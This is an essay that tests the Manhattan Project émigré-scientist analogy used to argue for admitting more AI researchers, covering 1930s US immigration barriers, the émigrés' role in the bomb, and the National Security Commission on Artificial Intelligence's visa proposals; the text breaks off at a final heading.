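# Émigré scientists, the Manhattan Project and the case for admitting AI researchers

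## The argument, and how the scientists reached the United States

The Manhattan Project was the US-led wartime programme, with British and Canadian partners, that built the first atomic bombs. Many of its best-known scientists were émigrés, including Enrico Fermi, Hans Bethe, Leo Szilard and Edward Teller. They had left Europe for Britain or the United States, in most cases because the Nazis or their allies had taken away their jobs or threatened their families. Americans who favour admitting more foreign scientists often point to them, and the example is now also used to argue for admitting more artificial intelligence researchers.

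Jeremy Neufeld, who directs immigration policy at the Institute for Progress, a research organisation concerned with innovation, put that case to Congress's Joint Economic Committee in March 2026. The United States built the atom bomb, as Neufeld argued in *Keeping our Promises* (2026), by recruiting the world's best minds and placing them in the world's best institutions, and it could do so again. A few months earlier Neufeld (2025), in *Aligning High-Skilled Immigration Policy with National Strategy*, had complained that a country which built the bomb "by importing brains" now makes such people draw lots. The analogy rests on four premises:

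1. The émigrés were decisive to the bomb. A writer in The New Atlantis names Teller, Szilard, John von Neumann and Albert Einstein among those who made the project possible.
2. The United States got them because its doors were open. Hoff and Kessler (2024), in *STEMming the Crisis*, cite Einstein and Fermi and hold that the country recruited immigrants as well as welcoming them.
3. AI now depends on a similarly small, scarce and mobile group. Neufeld argues in rebuilding.tech's *Launching Project Paperclip 2.0 to Recruit Top Scientists* that a few "superstar talents" can settle, by where they go, which country leads in a field such as AI.
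4. More visas and green cards would bring that group in. Neufeld's own proposals run from 80 green cards a year for hand-picked scientists to a general expansion.

A green card gives its holder permanent residence, and the law sets aside about 140,000 a year for employment, including those for workers' spouses and children. The H-1B is a temporary visa for skilled jobs. For most employers, new H-1B visas are capped at 85,000 a year and allocated by lottery, but universities are exempt from the cap. The O-1 is a temporary visa for people of extraordinary ability and has no cap. The scientists of the 1930s came under a quite different law.

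### Who left, and when

Adolf Hitler became chancellor of Germany in January 1933, and on 7 April his government passed the Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service. According to Physics Today's *The scientific exodus from Nazi Germany* (2018), it required the immediate dismissal of state employees who had even one Jewish grandparent, and of political opponents of the Nazi Party. German professors were civil servants, so the law applied to university physicists. Some Jewish academics kept their posts at first under exemptions, including one for service in the First World War, but the government revoked the exemptions after the Nuremberg racial laws of September 1935. The Nobel laureate James Franck, at Göttingen, was exempt because of his war service but resigned anyway on 17 April 1933.

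Estimates of how many scholars lost their posts depend on who is included and the period covered. Edward Hartshorne, an American sociologist, made the first serious tally in 1937. He counted 1,145 dismissals by April 1936, or 14.3% of the teaching staff in German higher education. The historians Grüttner and Kinas, in *Die Vertreibung von Wissenschaftlern aus den deutschen Universitäten 1933–1945*, checked his work against the files of four universities and found 385 dismissals where he had 386. But the purge continued after Hartshorne's count ended, and in 1938 he raised his estimate for the universities alone from 16.3% to 21.3%. A much larger figure, 39%, comes from a 1956 study by Christian von Ferber. Grüttner and Kinas reject it as a measure of emigration because it includes deaths and ordinary departures.

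*Persecution and Escape* (2024), by the economists Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues, is the most complete recent work. It puts the loss at around 20% of all German academics by 1939 and includes a census of 1,370 dismissed academics of Jewish origin, as defined by the 1933 law. Losses varied widely between universities. By Hartshorne's count, Berlin and Frankfurt each lost about a third of their teachers, while Tübingen, where Bethe taught, lost three out of 185.

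In physics, the purge fell heavily on the top of the field. Figures for the share of physicists affected run from 15% to 25%, though they do not all measure the same thing. The historian Ute Deichmann told the Minnesota Daily that between 16% and 25% of physicists emigrated. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Scientific Exodus* (2014) reports that a quarter of German physicists lost their jobs, including eleven past or future Nobel laureates. Physics Today gives a lower share, 15% of university physicists, but this group accounted for 64% of all citations to German physics.

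Five years later, in 1938, Mussolini's government in Italy passed its own anti-Semitic laws. These drove out Emilio Segrè, who was Jewish, and Fermi, whose wife, Laura, was also Jewish. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Scientist Refugees and the Manhattan Project*, the Fermi family left for the United States after the Nobel ceremony that year.

The table gives the routes of ten scientists who later worked on the bomb. Four of them (Szilard, Wigner, von Neumann and Teller) belonged to a group of Hungarians jokingly nicknamed "the Martians".

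| Scientist | Left | When, and by what route | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eugene Wigner | Germany (from Hungary) | Princeton hired him in 1930 | A job offer |
| John von Neumann | Germany (from Hungary) | Princeton hired him in 1930 | A job offer |
| Leo Szilard | Germany (from Hungary) | To England in 1933, later to the United States | Nazi racial laws |
| James Franck | Germany | Resigned in April 1933, then took a US post | Gave up his chair although exempt |
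| Hans Bethe | Germany | Manchester and Copenhagen, then Cornell in 1935 | Lost his post under the 1933 law |
| Edward Teller | Germany (from Hungary) | By way of Copenhagen; United States in 1935 | Jewish, and without German citizenship |
| Felix Bloch | Germany (from Switzerland) | On the 1936 list of displaced scholars | Lost his place in German physics |
| Victor Weisskopf | Germany | On the 1936 list of displaced scholars | Lost his place in German physics |
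| Enrico Fermi | Italy | 1938, after the Nobel ceremony | His wife was Jewish |
| Emilio Segrè | Italy | After the laws of 1938 | Jewish |

All ten appear in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *List of European Refugees*, though the word "refugee" fits some of them better than others. Princeton hired Wigner and von Neumann three years before Hitler took power, the same year the California Institute of Technology recruited another Hungarian, Theodore von Kármán. Wigner is nonetheless on the 1936 list of displaced scholars and in Becker and colleagues' census, so he evidently still had a German position to lose. The purge helps explain why he did not go back, but he had gone to Princeton before it began, and the appeal of a good American job seems enough to explain that move.

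Other émigrés reached the project through Britain. Otto Frisch, Rudolf Peierls and Klaus Fuchs all took refuge there in 1933. Of the physicists on the 1936 list whom Physics Today could trace, 36 went first to Britain and 30 to the United States. British academics had organised quickly. In April 1933 the economist William Beveridge founded the Academic Assistance Council, with the physicist Ernest Rutherford as its president, and under a later name it helped more than 2,500 scholars reach Britain. Many of the posts were temporary, and more scientists moved on across the Atlantic when British universities ran short of money. The United States therefore owed part of its gain to Britain's willingness to take people in first.

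### Quotas, professors and consuls

The Immigration Act of 1924 set national-origins quotas, which were annual limits on immigration by country of birth and stayed in force until 1965. A scholar fleeing Germany in the 1930s could apply for a place in the German quota like anyone else, or try for a "non-quota" visa that the same act offered to professors.

The quotas had room for many more refugees than the United States admitted. Laurel Leff, who teaches journalism at Northeastern University, wrote the main study of the scholars who failed to get in, *Well worth saving* (2019). In an interview with Inside Higher Ed, Leff estimated that about 550,000 refugees from Nazi Europe could have entered under the quotas between 1933 and 1945, but only 200,000 did. The quotas were mostly or wholly filled only in 1938 and 1939. In the other years, the consuls who issued visas kept the numbers down. They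 had wide discretion to refuse anyone they thought likely to become a public charge or a security threat, and the State Department wanted as few immigrants as possible. Leff attributes this to xenophobia and anti-Semitism in the department, and to a particular distrust of German academics. In 1933 the American consul in Berlin, George Messersmith, described the German professor as "a very different type of man" from his American counterpart.

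The professors' visa, under section 4(d) of the act, had no numerical limit. It was for people who had been professors abroad and meant to continue that work in the United States. According to Leff, the State Department read the provision so narrowly that few could use it. Applicants had to show two years of continuous teaching immediately before immigrating, which most of those dismissed in 1933 could no longer do by the middle of the decade. The teaching had to have been in a classroom, so researchers and librarians did not qualify, and at an institution the department recognised, which ruled out Berlin's Jewish seminary. Applicants also needed an appointment at an American university, for one year or sometimes two, and that job too had to involve classroom teaching. Only 944 scholars, not counting their spouses and children, got the visa between 1933 and 1941, and Leff thinks thousands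 more could have.

The rule about appointments gave American universities a large say in who escaped, and many were reluctant to appoint refugees. During the Depression, administrators worried about pensions for older refugees and about younger ones competing with Americans for posts. Anti-Semitism was also open. Some departments would have only one Jewish member, and Hamilton College would consider only "Aryans". The Nation's *WWII’s Refugee Academics and the Myth of a Welcoming American Academy* recounts from Leff's book that the president of Dartmouth asked the Rockefeller Foundation in 1940 for an economic historian who was not "obviously Jewish". That excluded Marc Bloch, one of France's leading historians, who later joined the Resistance and was executed by firing squad in 1944. Shindler's *Review of Laurel Leff’s Well Worth Saving* reports that George Washington University was advised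 not to hire even Teller, a future leader of the weapons programme.

### The committees, and the people they left behind

Private bodies did much of the work of getting scholars past these obstacles. The best known was the Emergency Committee in Aid of Displaced Foreign Scholars. American academics set it up in New York in 1933, as the New York Public Library's catalogue of the *Emergency Committee in Aid of Displaced Foreign Scholars records* shows, although the nuclear museum's history credits the US government. The committee paid part of a refugee's salary for a temporary appointment, usually of two years, and a foundation or another donor paid the rest. A university could therefore hire a refugee at little cost, and the refugee had the job offer that the consul wanted to see.

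More than 6,000 scholars applied to the committee, and it supported 335 of them, under 6%. Roughly 100 of those it helped were physicists, by the nuclear museum's figures, so the field that mattered most to the bomb had a large share of the places. The acceptance rate shows how selective the rescue was, but it is a poor guide to how many people the country turned away, since a scholar whom the committee refused might still find another sponsor or another country. Leff offers the numbers only as an indication. In 1940 the Rockefeller Foundation began its own emergency programme. One of its officers, Thomas Appleget, argued against letting anyone else choose the scholars, saying that no other organisation was so well equipped to do it (the Rockefeller Archive Center reproduces the passage).

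Leff's book follows eight academics who were still in Europe at the end of the 1930s, two of them physicists. Marie Anna Schirmann had been unable, as a woman, to get the credential that led to tenure, so she held only a junior position, which American universities counted against her. Hedwig Kohn, formerly of the University of Breslau, had reached Sweden by 1940 but faced being sent back. Her former teacher Rudolf Ladenburg, who was at Princeton, enlisted the American Association of University Women, which wrote to the presidents of seven colleges asking whether any would hire her. One of the eight academics obtained both a teaching offer and a non-quota visa. Leff concludes that a candidate needed to be world-class and well connected, and preferably male, neither too old nor too young, politically moderate, and not "too Jewish".

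Becker and colleagues give a less bleak picture. Of the Jewish academics in their census, 74% had emigrated by the start of 1939 and 81% by the start of 1945, compared with 31% and 51% of German Jews as a whole. The Nazis murdered 6% of the academics, directly or indirectly. By 1945 the United States had taken in 473, more than any other country, and Britain 246. The two accounts differ partly because they cover different groups. The census covers people who held posts in Germany, most of whom lost them early and had several years to get out. Leff also counts scholars from countries that Germany occupied later, who had far less time.

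The economists agree with Leff that connections mattered, and have measured the effect. Exemptions in the 1933 law delayed some dismissals, so the number of colleagues who had to leave early varied, more or less by accident, from one academic to another. Academics with ten more ties to early émigrés were about five percentage points more likely to have emigrated by 1939, and they tended to go where those colleagues had gone. The mathematician Richard Courant, for example, left Göttingen in 1933 and moved to New York University a year later. He found his younger colleague Fritz John a temporary post at Cambridge, then a permanent one in Kentucky, and eventually brought him to New York.

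The premise that open doors brought the émigrés is therefore wrong as its supporters put it. Congress had passed a restrictive law, and consuls applied it more harshly than the quotas required. An elite got through because universities had jobs to offer, foundations had money for salaries, and colleagues already abroad wrote letters. This can fairly be called a success of recruitment, and even the published summary of Leff's book describes the rescue as in many ways a triumph. But the country also lost people it could have had. Those losses are a better argument for wider admission than the bomb is, because the émigrés who worked on it in America had managed to get in despite the restrictions.

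## How decisive the émigrés were to the bomb

The émigrés had the most influence before 1942, when the main task was to work out whether a bomb was possible and to persuade governments that it was. After that, most of the money and labour went into factories that American companies built and ran.

### Getting a government interested

In a chain reaction, each nucleus that splits releases neutrons that split others. Szilard thought of this in 1933, before anyone knew of an element that would behave that way. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner, by then a refugee in Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split. Others soon saw that a chain reaction might be possible, so by the outbreak of war the idea no longer depended on Szilard. In Paris, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's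 group raised the possibility in print in April 1939 and filed a patent for a uranium explosive in May.

Szilard did more as a lobbyist. In August 1939 he and Wigner drafted a letter for Einstein to sign, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might develop atomic weapons. In October Roosevelt appointed an Advisory Committee on Uranium. *The Manhattan Project and predecessor organizations*, a set of staff lists from the American Institute of Physics, gives the committee's first members as Lyman Briggs, its chairman, and two military officers. A subcommittee of scientists joined them only in June 1940. That spring the British scientific attaché in Washington had reported that American scientists were looking into fission but expected no military use for it. The letter led to the committee, but the decision to build a bomb came two years later and mostly for other reasons.

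### A calculation in Birmingham

The main reason was a memorandum that Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wrote at the University of Birmingham. Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238 and only 0.7% uranium-235, a lighter form that splits much more readily. Any lump of uranium loses neutrons through its surface, and a small lump loses too many to sustain a chain reaction. The smallest amount that can sustain one is called the critical mass. The French physicist Francis Perrin had put it at about 40 tonnes for natural uranium, and Peierls had also expected a figure in tons, far more than an aircraft could carry.

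Early in 1940 Frisch used a formula Peierls had worked out the year before to estimate how much pure uranium-235 would sustain a chain reaction driven by the fast neutrons that fission releases. He got less than a kilogram. In March the two men wrote a secret account of how such a bomb would work and what it would do. They estimated that a five-kilogram bomb would equal several thousand tons of dynamite. *The atomic bomb* (2026) points out that they were building on Szilard's ideas and on experiments by Joliot-Curie's group.

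Frisch and Peierls underestimated the critical mass of uranium-235 by a factor of about 100. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021) gives their figure as 0.6 kg and traces the later revisions. In the summer of 1941 a British committee thought 9 kg most likely and 43 kg the pessimistic case. That November a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences gave only a range of 2 to 100 kg, and by March 1943 the physicists at Los Alamos had settled on about 60 kg. Their argument still held because an aircraft could carry 60 kg too, but the error made separating enough uranium-235 look far easier than it was.

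Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*, think Frisch and Peierls's calculation took only a few days and that good theorists elsewhere could have done it. But those theorists did not. At Liverpool, James Chadwick and the Polish refugee Joseph Rotblat had tried and reached no conclusion. In London, George Thomson had given up on a chain reaction in natural uranium. In May 1941, more than a year after the memorandum, the National Academy committee was still describing a bomb that used slow neutrons, even though American scientists had attended British meetings on the subject. Frisch and Peierls also had time, because Britain classed them as enemy aliens and would not let them work on radar.

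The memorandum led Britain to set up the MAUD Committee, chaired by Thomson, in April 1940. The committee at first excluded the two refugees on security grounds, then let them into a technical subcommittee in September. In July 1941 it reported that a bomb was feasible and might be ready in as little as two years. Mark Oliphant, the Australian physicist who ran the Birmingham laboratory, flew to the United States in August and discovered that the findings had not reached the key people there. He spoke to Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, who spoke to other senior physicists. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Vannevar Bush, who directed wartime research, and his deputy, James Conant, acted on the British findings at once. They strengthened the uranium committee, putting Fermi in charge of theory and the American chemist Harold Urey in charge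 of isotope separation. On 9 October Bush used the British data to brief Roosevelt.

By then, American physicists were approaching the idea of a fast-neutron bomb on their own. In July 1941, at about the time of the MAUD report, Lawrence raised the possibility in the National Academy committee's second report, though he had a different explosive in mind, plutonium.

### Plutonium and the reactors

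Plutonium was mainly a Berkeley discovery. A June 1940 paper by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson led to it. By May 1941 Glenn Seaborg's group, which included Segrè, had made a tiny sample of plutonium-239 and shown that slow neutrons split it more readily than they split uranium-235. Making it by the kilogram required a reactor, or "pile", in which some of the uranium-238 captures neutrons and turns into plutonium.

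Émigrés led much of the science at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. Its director, Arthur Compton, was American, but Fermi led its physics group and Wigner its theoretical group. Szilard coordinated the uranium supply and pressed manufacturers for purer graphite, which was needed to slow neutrons so that they would split more nuclei. The graphite had to be free of boron, which absorbs neutrons. By the time Fermi's pile produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction, on 2 December 1942, he had more than 350 tonnes of graphite and about 40 tonnes of uranium metal and oxide available.

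It is hard to name an American who could have replaced Fermi, who was equally good at theory and experiment. Still, other people could work out the underlying physics. Popp and colleagues note that Werner Heisenberg and Robert Döpel built a pile in Leipzig that multiplied neutrons around May 1942, slightly before Fermi's group did the same with graphite. The Leipzig pile held 570 kg of uranium, but Heisenberg never had anything like Fermi's materials, and by December the two programmes were no longer comparable.

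Wigner's group then designed the water-cooled reactors for Hanford, in Washington State, and the chemical company DuPont built them. The first one started up in September 1944 but soon shut down, because the reaction produced xenon, which absorbs neutrons. DuPont's engineers had insisted on room for more fuel than the physicists wanted, and the extra fuel overcame the xenon. So both Wigner, a Hungarian theorist, and DuPont's cautious engineers contributed to producing the plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb.

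### Implosion

When the Los Alamos laboratory opened in 1943, physicists already understood the theory of the bomb in outline, as Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos* explains, but much of the engineering remained to be done. The simplest design was a gun that fired one piece of uranium-235 into another. This design would not work for plutonium, because reactor-made plutonium contains a second form, plutonium-240, which splits spontaneously and releases stray neutrons that would set off the reaction before the pieces had come together. The alternative was implosion, in which explosives crush a ball of plutonium from all sides at once. The detonators had to fire within about a microsecond of one another. In August 1944 Oppenheimer reorganised the whole laboratory around implosion.

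Seth Neddermeyer, an American, ran the first implosion experiments, starting in June 1943. Von Neumann, a consultant and the leading authority on the mathematics of shaped charges, helped design the explosive lenses, which shape the blast so that it squeezes the core evenly. Teller headed the theoretical group on implosion from March to June 1944, when he left to work on the hydrogen bomb and Peierls took over. That month George Kistiakowsky, a Ukrainian-born chemist who had come to America in peacetime, replaced Neddermeyer, and he later led the Explosives Division. Americans also did essential work. Robert Bacher ran the Weapon Physics Division, and Luis Alvarez's group developed the electric detonators. But émigrés held so many of the main positions that their absence would probably have hurt implosion more than any other work at Los Alamos.

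Work on the uranium bomb would have suffered less without the émigrés. Its gun design was simpler, Americans led the work on it, and it was ready before there was enough uranium-235 for it. By mid-August 1945 the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had produced about 70 kg of enriched uranium, enough for one bomb.

### How many émigrés were in T-Division?

Bethe's Theoretical Division, or T-Division, calculated critical masses and modelled implosions. Writers sometimes cite one of two figures for its Jewish members to show how much the project owed to refugees.

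Los Alamos National Laboratory says about two-thirds of the division's leaders in May 1945 were Jewish. The claim comes from Jack Shlachter, a physicist and rabbi who later led the division. In the laboratory's *A note on the door*, Shlachter describes finding a roster dated 10 May 1945 tacked to his boss's door and noticing that six of the eight leaders listed had Jewish names. That is three-quarters, slightly more than the laboratory's other figure of two-thirds.

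The other figure, 18 Jewish members out of 86, or 21%, comes from Intermountain Histories' *Jewish Contribution to the Manhattan Project*, which gives no source for it. The same article says Jewish scientists led five of the eight groups and wrongly names Bethe and von Neumann among those leaders. Bethe ran the whole division, and von Neumann was a consultant. The American Bazaar (2025) repeated the passage, including the mistake, in a column calling for more openness to foreign talent.

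The figures differ mainly because one covers only the division's leaders and the other covers its whole staff. Los Alamos Daily Post's *History Of Jews In LANL's Theoretical Division Discussed At Public Presentation* puts the staff at roughly 80, so Jewish scientists could easily have made up a much smaller share of the staff than of the leaders. Neither figure is a count of émigrés. Richard Feynman was a New Yorker, Robert Serber came from Philadelphia, and Joseph Hirschfelder's family had been in America for generations. AIP's lists allow a better count. By May 1945 the division had nine senior posts, Bethe's and the leadership of eight groups. Émigrés held four of them (Bethe, Peierls, Victor Weisskopf and George Placzek), a large share but well short of two-thirds.

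Lists of "refugees" need the same care. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's list includes Fermi's two children and the physicist Isidor Rabi, whom the museum elsewhere describes as a peacetime immigrant.

### The factories

Most of the Manhattan Project was construction and industrial production. Popp and colleagues put its total cost at $2 billion and give these figures for the main sites:

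| Site | Task | Cost | Workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | Separating uranium-235 | About $1.2 billion | Nearly 20,000 builders at the peak on each of the two largest plants |
| Hanford | Making plutonium | About $390 million | 22,500 on average |
| Los Alamos | Designing and assembling the bombs | About $74 million | Some 2,500 scientists, engineers and machinists at the peak |

So the laboratory where the émigrés were most prominent accounted for less than 4% of the spending. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in mid-1944, and about 485,000 had worked on it at some point by August 1945. To keep Hanford staffed, DuPont interviewed 262,000 applicants and hired 94,000. The electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge, which grew out of Lawrence's work, used more than 12,000 tons of Treasury silver in its magnets. By the end of the war, Oak Ridge was consuming close to 1% of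 the country's electricity. General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in command, chose the sites and contractors and drove the work forward.

Spending is a poor guide to who was indispensable, since the factories would have been useless without a design. But Britain shows how far good physicists could get without the factories. It had Frisch, Peierls and the MAUD report, and in 1941 its project was ahead of the American one. British officials later estimated that building their own bomb would take about 20,000 workers and 500,000 tons of steel, and that the plutonium plant alone would take up to five years. They decided to seek American cooperation again before attempting it.

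### What historians make of it

Historians who put the émigrés at the centre tend to focus on the early years. Laura Fermi did so in *Illustrious Immigrants* (1968), a history of the intellectual migration in which she had taken part. Richard Rhodes opens *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986) with Szilard in London and then follows the European physicists closely. Early on, a few people could make a great difference, and several of them were refugees with good reason to fear a German bomb.

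Daniel Kevles, Stanley Coben and Charles Weiner, who have studied American physics between the wars, give more weight to how strong the field already was in the United States when the refugees arrived. In the 1920s American foundations had paid for young physicists to study in Europe, and universities had brought European lecturers over. By 1933 the United States had strong departments and a generation of well-trained theorists, including Oppenheimer, who had taken his doctorate at Göttingen. It was also ahead in expensive equipment, with nine of the 14 cyclotrons (particle accelerators) running worldwide in 1939. On this view, the refugees strengthened a community that was already growing fast, which also helps explain why it could make such good use of them.

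Margaret Gowing, the official historian of the British project, and Ferenc Szasz, who wrote on the British scientists at Los Alamos, stress Britain's part. Gowing remarked how odd it was that Britain entrusted its greatest wartime secret to scientists it had barred from other war work. Groves thought that without British interest "there probably would have been no atomic bomb to drop on Hiroshima" (quoted in Gibson, 2022, *Looks can be deceiving*). The British and émigré contributions overlap, since the émigrés Frisch, Peierls and Rotblat all came to Los Alamos with the British mission.

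Gibson also quotes Alan Carr, the laboratory's senior historian, who believes the work would not have got done without "all of these people". Carr was including women, British scientists and the Hispanic and Native American workers who built much of the laboratory, so his remark is weak evidence that the refugees alone were decisive. More tellingly, Gibson reports that 17 Nobel laureates worked at Los Alamos as staff or consultants during the war, and that more than half were foreign-born.

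Much of the disagreement is about what "decisive" means. If it means that nobody would ever have built a bomb without the émigrés, the claim is very weak. The basic physics was in the journals by 1939, the French had a patent, and Americans discovered plutonium largely by themselves. The MAUD Committee's report, which the Nuclear Museum reproduces, argued that the weapon would matter even if the war ended first, because no nation would risk being caught without one.

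It is much easier to believe that the bomb would have come later without the émigrés. Without the memorandum there would have been no MAUD report in 1941, and Bush would have had a weaker case to put to Roosevelt. Lawrence was already thinking along similar lines, so the delay at that stage might have been only some months. Losing Fermi and Wigner in Chicago, and von Neumann, Peierls and Kistiakowsky at Los Alamos, would have added to it. Nobody can reliably estimate the total delay, but the first test took place in July 1945 and Japan surrendered in August, so even a few months could have meant that the war ended without the bomb.

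Two refugees in Birmingham did a good deal to bring about the decision of 1941, which determined when work on the factories began. This weakens the argument that the émigrés made no difference to the date of the bomb because the factories set the pace. The argument is partly right for the uranium bomb, since its designers were waiting for material by 1945.

### Did Germany lose the bomb by expelling them?

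According to the historian Mark Walker, Nazi officials and German scientists believed that nuclear weapons could not be ready in time for a war they expected to win quickly. By early 1942, when the war turned against them, the army wanted only projects that would produce results soon. Walker argues that the scientists did what they could with the resources they had and did not conspire to keep the bomb from Hitler. His explanation differs from that of the émigrés' admirers, who often say that Hitler threw away his own chance of a bomb. *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (Physics Today, 2022) calls Walker's 1989 book on the German project "still-definitive".

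Popp and colleagues agree that Germany never attempted anything on the American scale, but deny that its scientists tried as hard as they could. Using the actual costs and timings of the Manhattan Project, they conclude that Germany could not have built a uranium bomb, because it could not have spared the labour and electricity for another Oak Ridge or protected it from bombing. They find that it might just have built a few plutonium bombs by 1944 if it had begun a determined effort by about the middle of 1940. But Germany had just defeated France then and saw no need for such an effort. It also had no working cyclotron, and all the uranium metal it produced during the war, under 14 tonnes, would not have filled even the pilot reactor at Oak Ridge.

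These authors think the greatest obstacle to a German bomb was that nobody in Germany wrote an equivalent of the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, so officials never had a sound basis for a decision. The evidence is somewhat mixed. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016) cites an anonymous report to the army from spring 1942 that put the critical mass between 10 and 100 kg, an estimate that is about right and may have come from Heisenberg. Yet when Heisenberg, then a prisoner at Farm Hall in England, heard about Hiroshima, he doubted the news because he thought a bomb would need two tons of uranium-235. The Farm Hall transcripts are incomplete, and most survive only in English translation, but it seems unlikely that he had ever done the calculation carefully.

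The expulsions clearly helped the Allies, but it is much less clear that they kept Germany from building a bomb. The purge may have removed someone who would have matched Frisch and Peierls. But Germany still had Heisenberg, Hahn and other capable physicists, who had learned from many of the same teachers, and Popp and colleagues see no reason why they could not have done so. More talent also would not have given Germany a plant like Oak Ridge, or persuaded generals who thought the war was nearly won to back a bomb.

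## Who uses the episode, and what they ask for

The fullest official case for admitting more AI researchers came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up in 2018. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and it delivered its final report in March 2021. NSCAI asked for much the same visas and green cards as people who cite the émigré physicists often do, but its published case rests mainly on economics and on competition with China rather than on the Manhattan Project.

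### NSCAI's precedents

NSCAI's *Interim Report* (2019) contrasts AI with the Manhattan Project. The commissioners wrote that AI "is not hidden in a top secret Manhattan Project", so the country could not claim to have been surprised if it fell behind. They added that knowledge of AI was more widely spread and easier to obtain than knowledge of nuclear or stealth technology had been. Their examples of large-scale government funding were the Apollo programme and the Human Genome Project. They based their case for immigration on the labour market, arguing that AI experts were scarce everywhere and moved readily between countries, and that America already relied heavily on foreign ones.

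NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020) dealt with education and left foreign talent for later. The commission took up foreign talent in Chapter 10 of its *Draft Final Report* (2021), and then in *The Talent Competition*, the detailed plan of action published with that chapter in the final report. Both use Sputnik as the historical precedent. In 1958, the year after the Soviet Union launched the satellite, Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which authorised more than $1 billion for student loans, graduate fellowships and education at every level. NSCAI wanted a second such act, with 25,000 undergraduate scholarships, 5,000 doctoral fellowships and 500 postdoctoral posts over five years, at a cost of $7.2 billion. It credited the first act with helping to win the space race and noted that the number of college students rose from 3.6 million in 1960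 to 7.5 million in 1970, though the baby boom must explain a good part of that increase.

Sputnik is a precedent for training Americans, not for admitting immigrants, so NSCAI turned to economists for its case for immigration. The draft calls immigration "a national security imperative" and cites work by William Kerr, Gordon Hanson, Matthew Slaughter and others to support the claim that skilled immigrants speed up innovation, start companies and create jobs. According to the draft, immigrant inventors in the United States outnumbered American inventors abroad by fifteen to one in 2013, while Canada, Germany and Britain had all lost more inventors than they gained. The commissioners thought other countries would find this lead harder to copy than America's money or hardware. Neither the draft chapter nor the plan of action names any émigré physicists.

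The opening pages of the published report don't compare AI to the bomb either. According to the executive summary of NSCAI's *Final Report*, "no comfortable historical reference" captures what AI will do to national security. When Schmidt and Work discuss the cost in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, however, they cite President Eisenhower's decision in 1956 to spend $10 billion on interstate highways.

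### What the commission proposed

NSCAI wanted Congress to pass a National Security Immigration Act, and it asked government departments to make other changes under powers they already had. Its main proposals, several of them for graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), were these:

| Proposal | How it would work | Who would act |
|---|---|---|
| Green cards for new PhDs | Foreigners with a STEM doctorate from an accredited US university and a job offer in a STEM field would get permanent residence after security vetting, outside the overall and per-country caps | Congress |
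| More employment green cards | The annual limit would rise from 140,000 to 280,000 | Congress |
| Entrepreneur visa | Founders would get a limited trial period to build a company, and officials would look at the capital they had raised and the jobs they would create for Americans | Congress |
| Emerging-technology visa | The National Science Foundation would list critical technologies every three years, and students, researchers, founders and technologists in those fields could apply, outside other visa caps | Congress |
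| Wider O-1 criteria | Officials would define the criteria more clearly, require fewer than the present three out of eight, and give more credit for work in industry | Immigration service |
| Job portability | Holders of H-1B and other work visas could change employers more easily, including when a sponsor closed or withdrew its petition | Immigration service |
| Unused green cards | The government would issue the green cards, more than 326,000 by 2009, that agencies had failed to use | Homeland Security and State Departments, or Congress |

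The commissioners admitted that the proposal for PhDs was bold, but it had a precedent in Congress. In 2013 the Senate passed a bill that would also have exempted people with STEM master's degrees from American universities. Doubling the number of employment green cards would have done less for AI than it might appear. Fewer than half of the 140,000 go to the workers themselves, so the change would have given permanent residence to fewer than 70,000 extra workers a year, across every qualifying occupation. NSCAI wanted to emphasize STEM and AI, but its draft amendment changes only the number.

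Green cards go unused because agencies are afraid of exceeding the annual limits and usually stop short of them. About 506,000 employment green cards had gone unused in this way by 2009, and Congress had recovered roughly 180,000 of them through special laws. The case for job portability also starts from the shortage. Someone waiting for a green card, sometimes for decades, depends on the sponsoring employer and so cannot easily leave or bargain for better pay. A 2016 rule lets such workers apply for a one-year permit to work for any employer, but only in cases such as serious illness or retaliation by the sponsoring employer.

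The O-1 visa has no numerical limit, but its criteria favour prizes and academic publications. They suit a university scientist better than an engineer who has built important systems inside a company and published little. When NSCAI was writing, the government issued about 15,000 to 18,000 new O-1 visas a year. Refugee scholars faced a similar problem in the 1930s. The professors' visa in the 1924 act also had no numerical limit, but the State Department kept the numbers down by defining a professor narrowly. Of all the commission's ideas, its idea about the O-1 has the closest parallel in the history of the émigrés, although the commission did not draw that parallel.

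### Drawing people away from China

NSCAI also wanted to slow China down. It thought drawing experts out of rival countries mattered as much as gaining them for America. The draft cites a complaint by a senior Communist Party official that "the number of top talents lost in China ranks first in the world". The commissioners reasoned that if America took still more of them, the party would have to either lose those people or forbid its citizens to study and work in the United States. They also wanted to avoid draining talent from America's friends and allies. But it is hard to see how they would have avoided this, because apart from the security vetting, their proposals treat Canadian and Chinese applicants alike.

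NSCAI took seriously the risk that some of the newcomers might pass technology to China, but considered immigration restrictions "far too blunt a tool" for dealing with it. It argued that if American companies could not bring people in, they would move laboratories to where the people were, possibly to China, and technology would leak faster from there.

Schmidt was blunter at a House hearing in March 2021, saying it was "stupid" to educate a brilliant quantum physicist and then send him to China to build a programme that competes with America's military work, "which indeed is what we did". The Washington Times (2021) also reports that another commissioner, Gilman Louie, told the hearing that people who earn doctorates in science and technology should get a visa to stay. Law360's *AI Commission Urges Nixing Visa Limits For STEM Workers* reports that the commission's two leaders made a similar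 request to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

This is the closest NSCAI comes to the story of German physics, in which one country's loss was its enemy's gain. But Germany forced its scientists out, while China is trying to keep its own and win back those who have left. The United States would have to compete with a rival for these scientists, which it never had to do for Bethe or Fermi.

### Schmidt's later campaign

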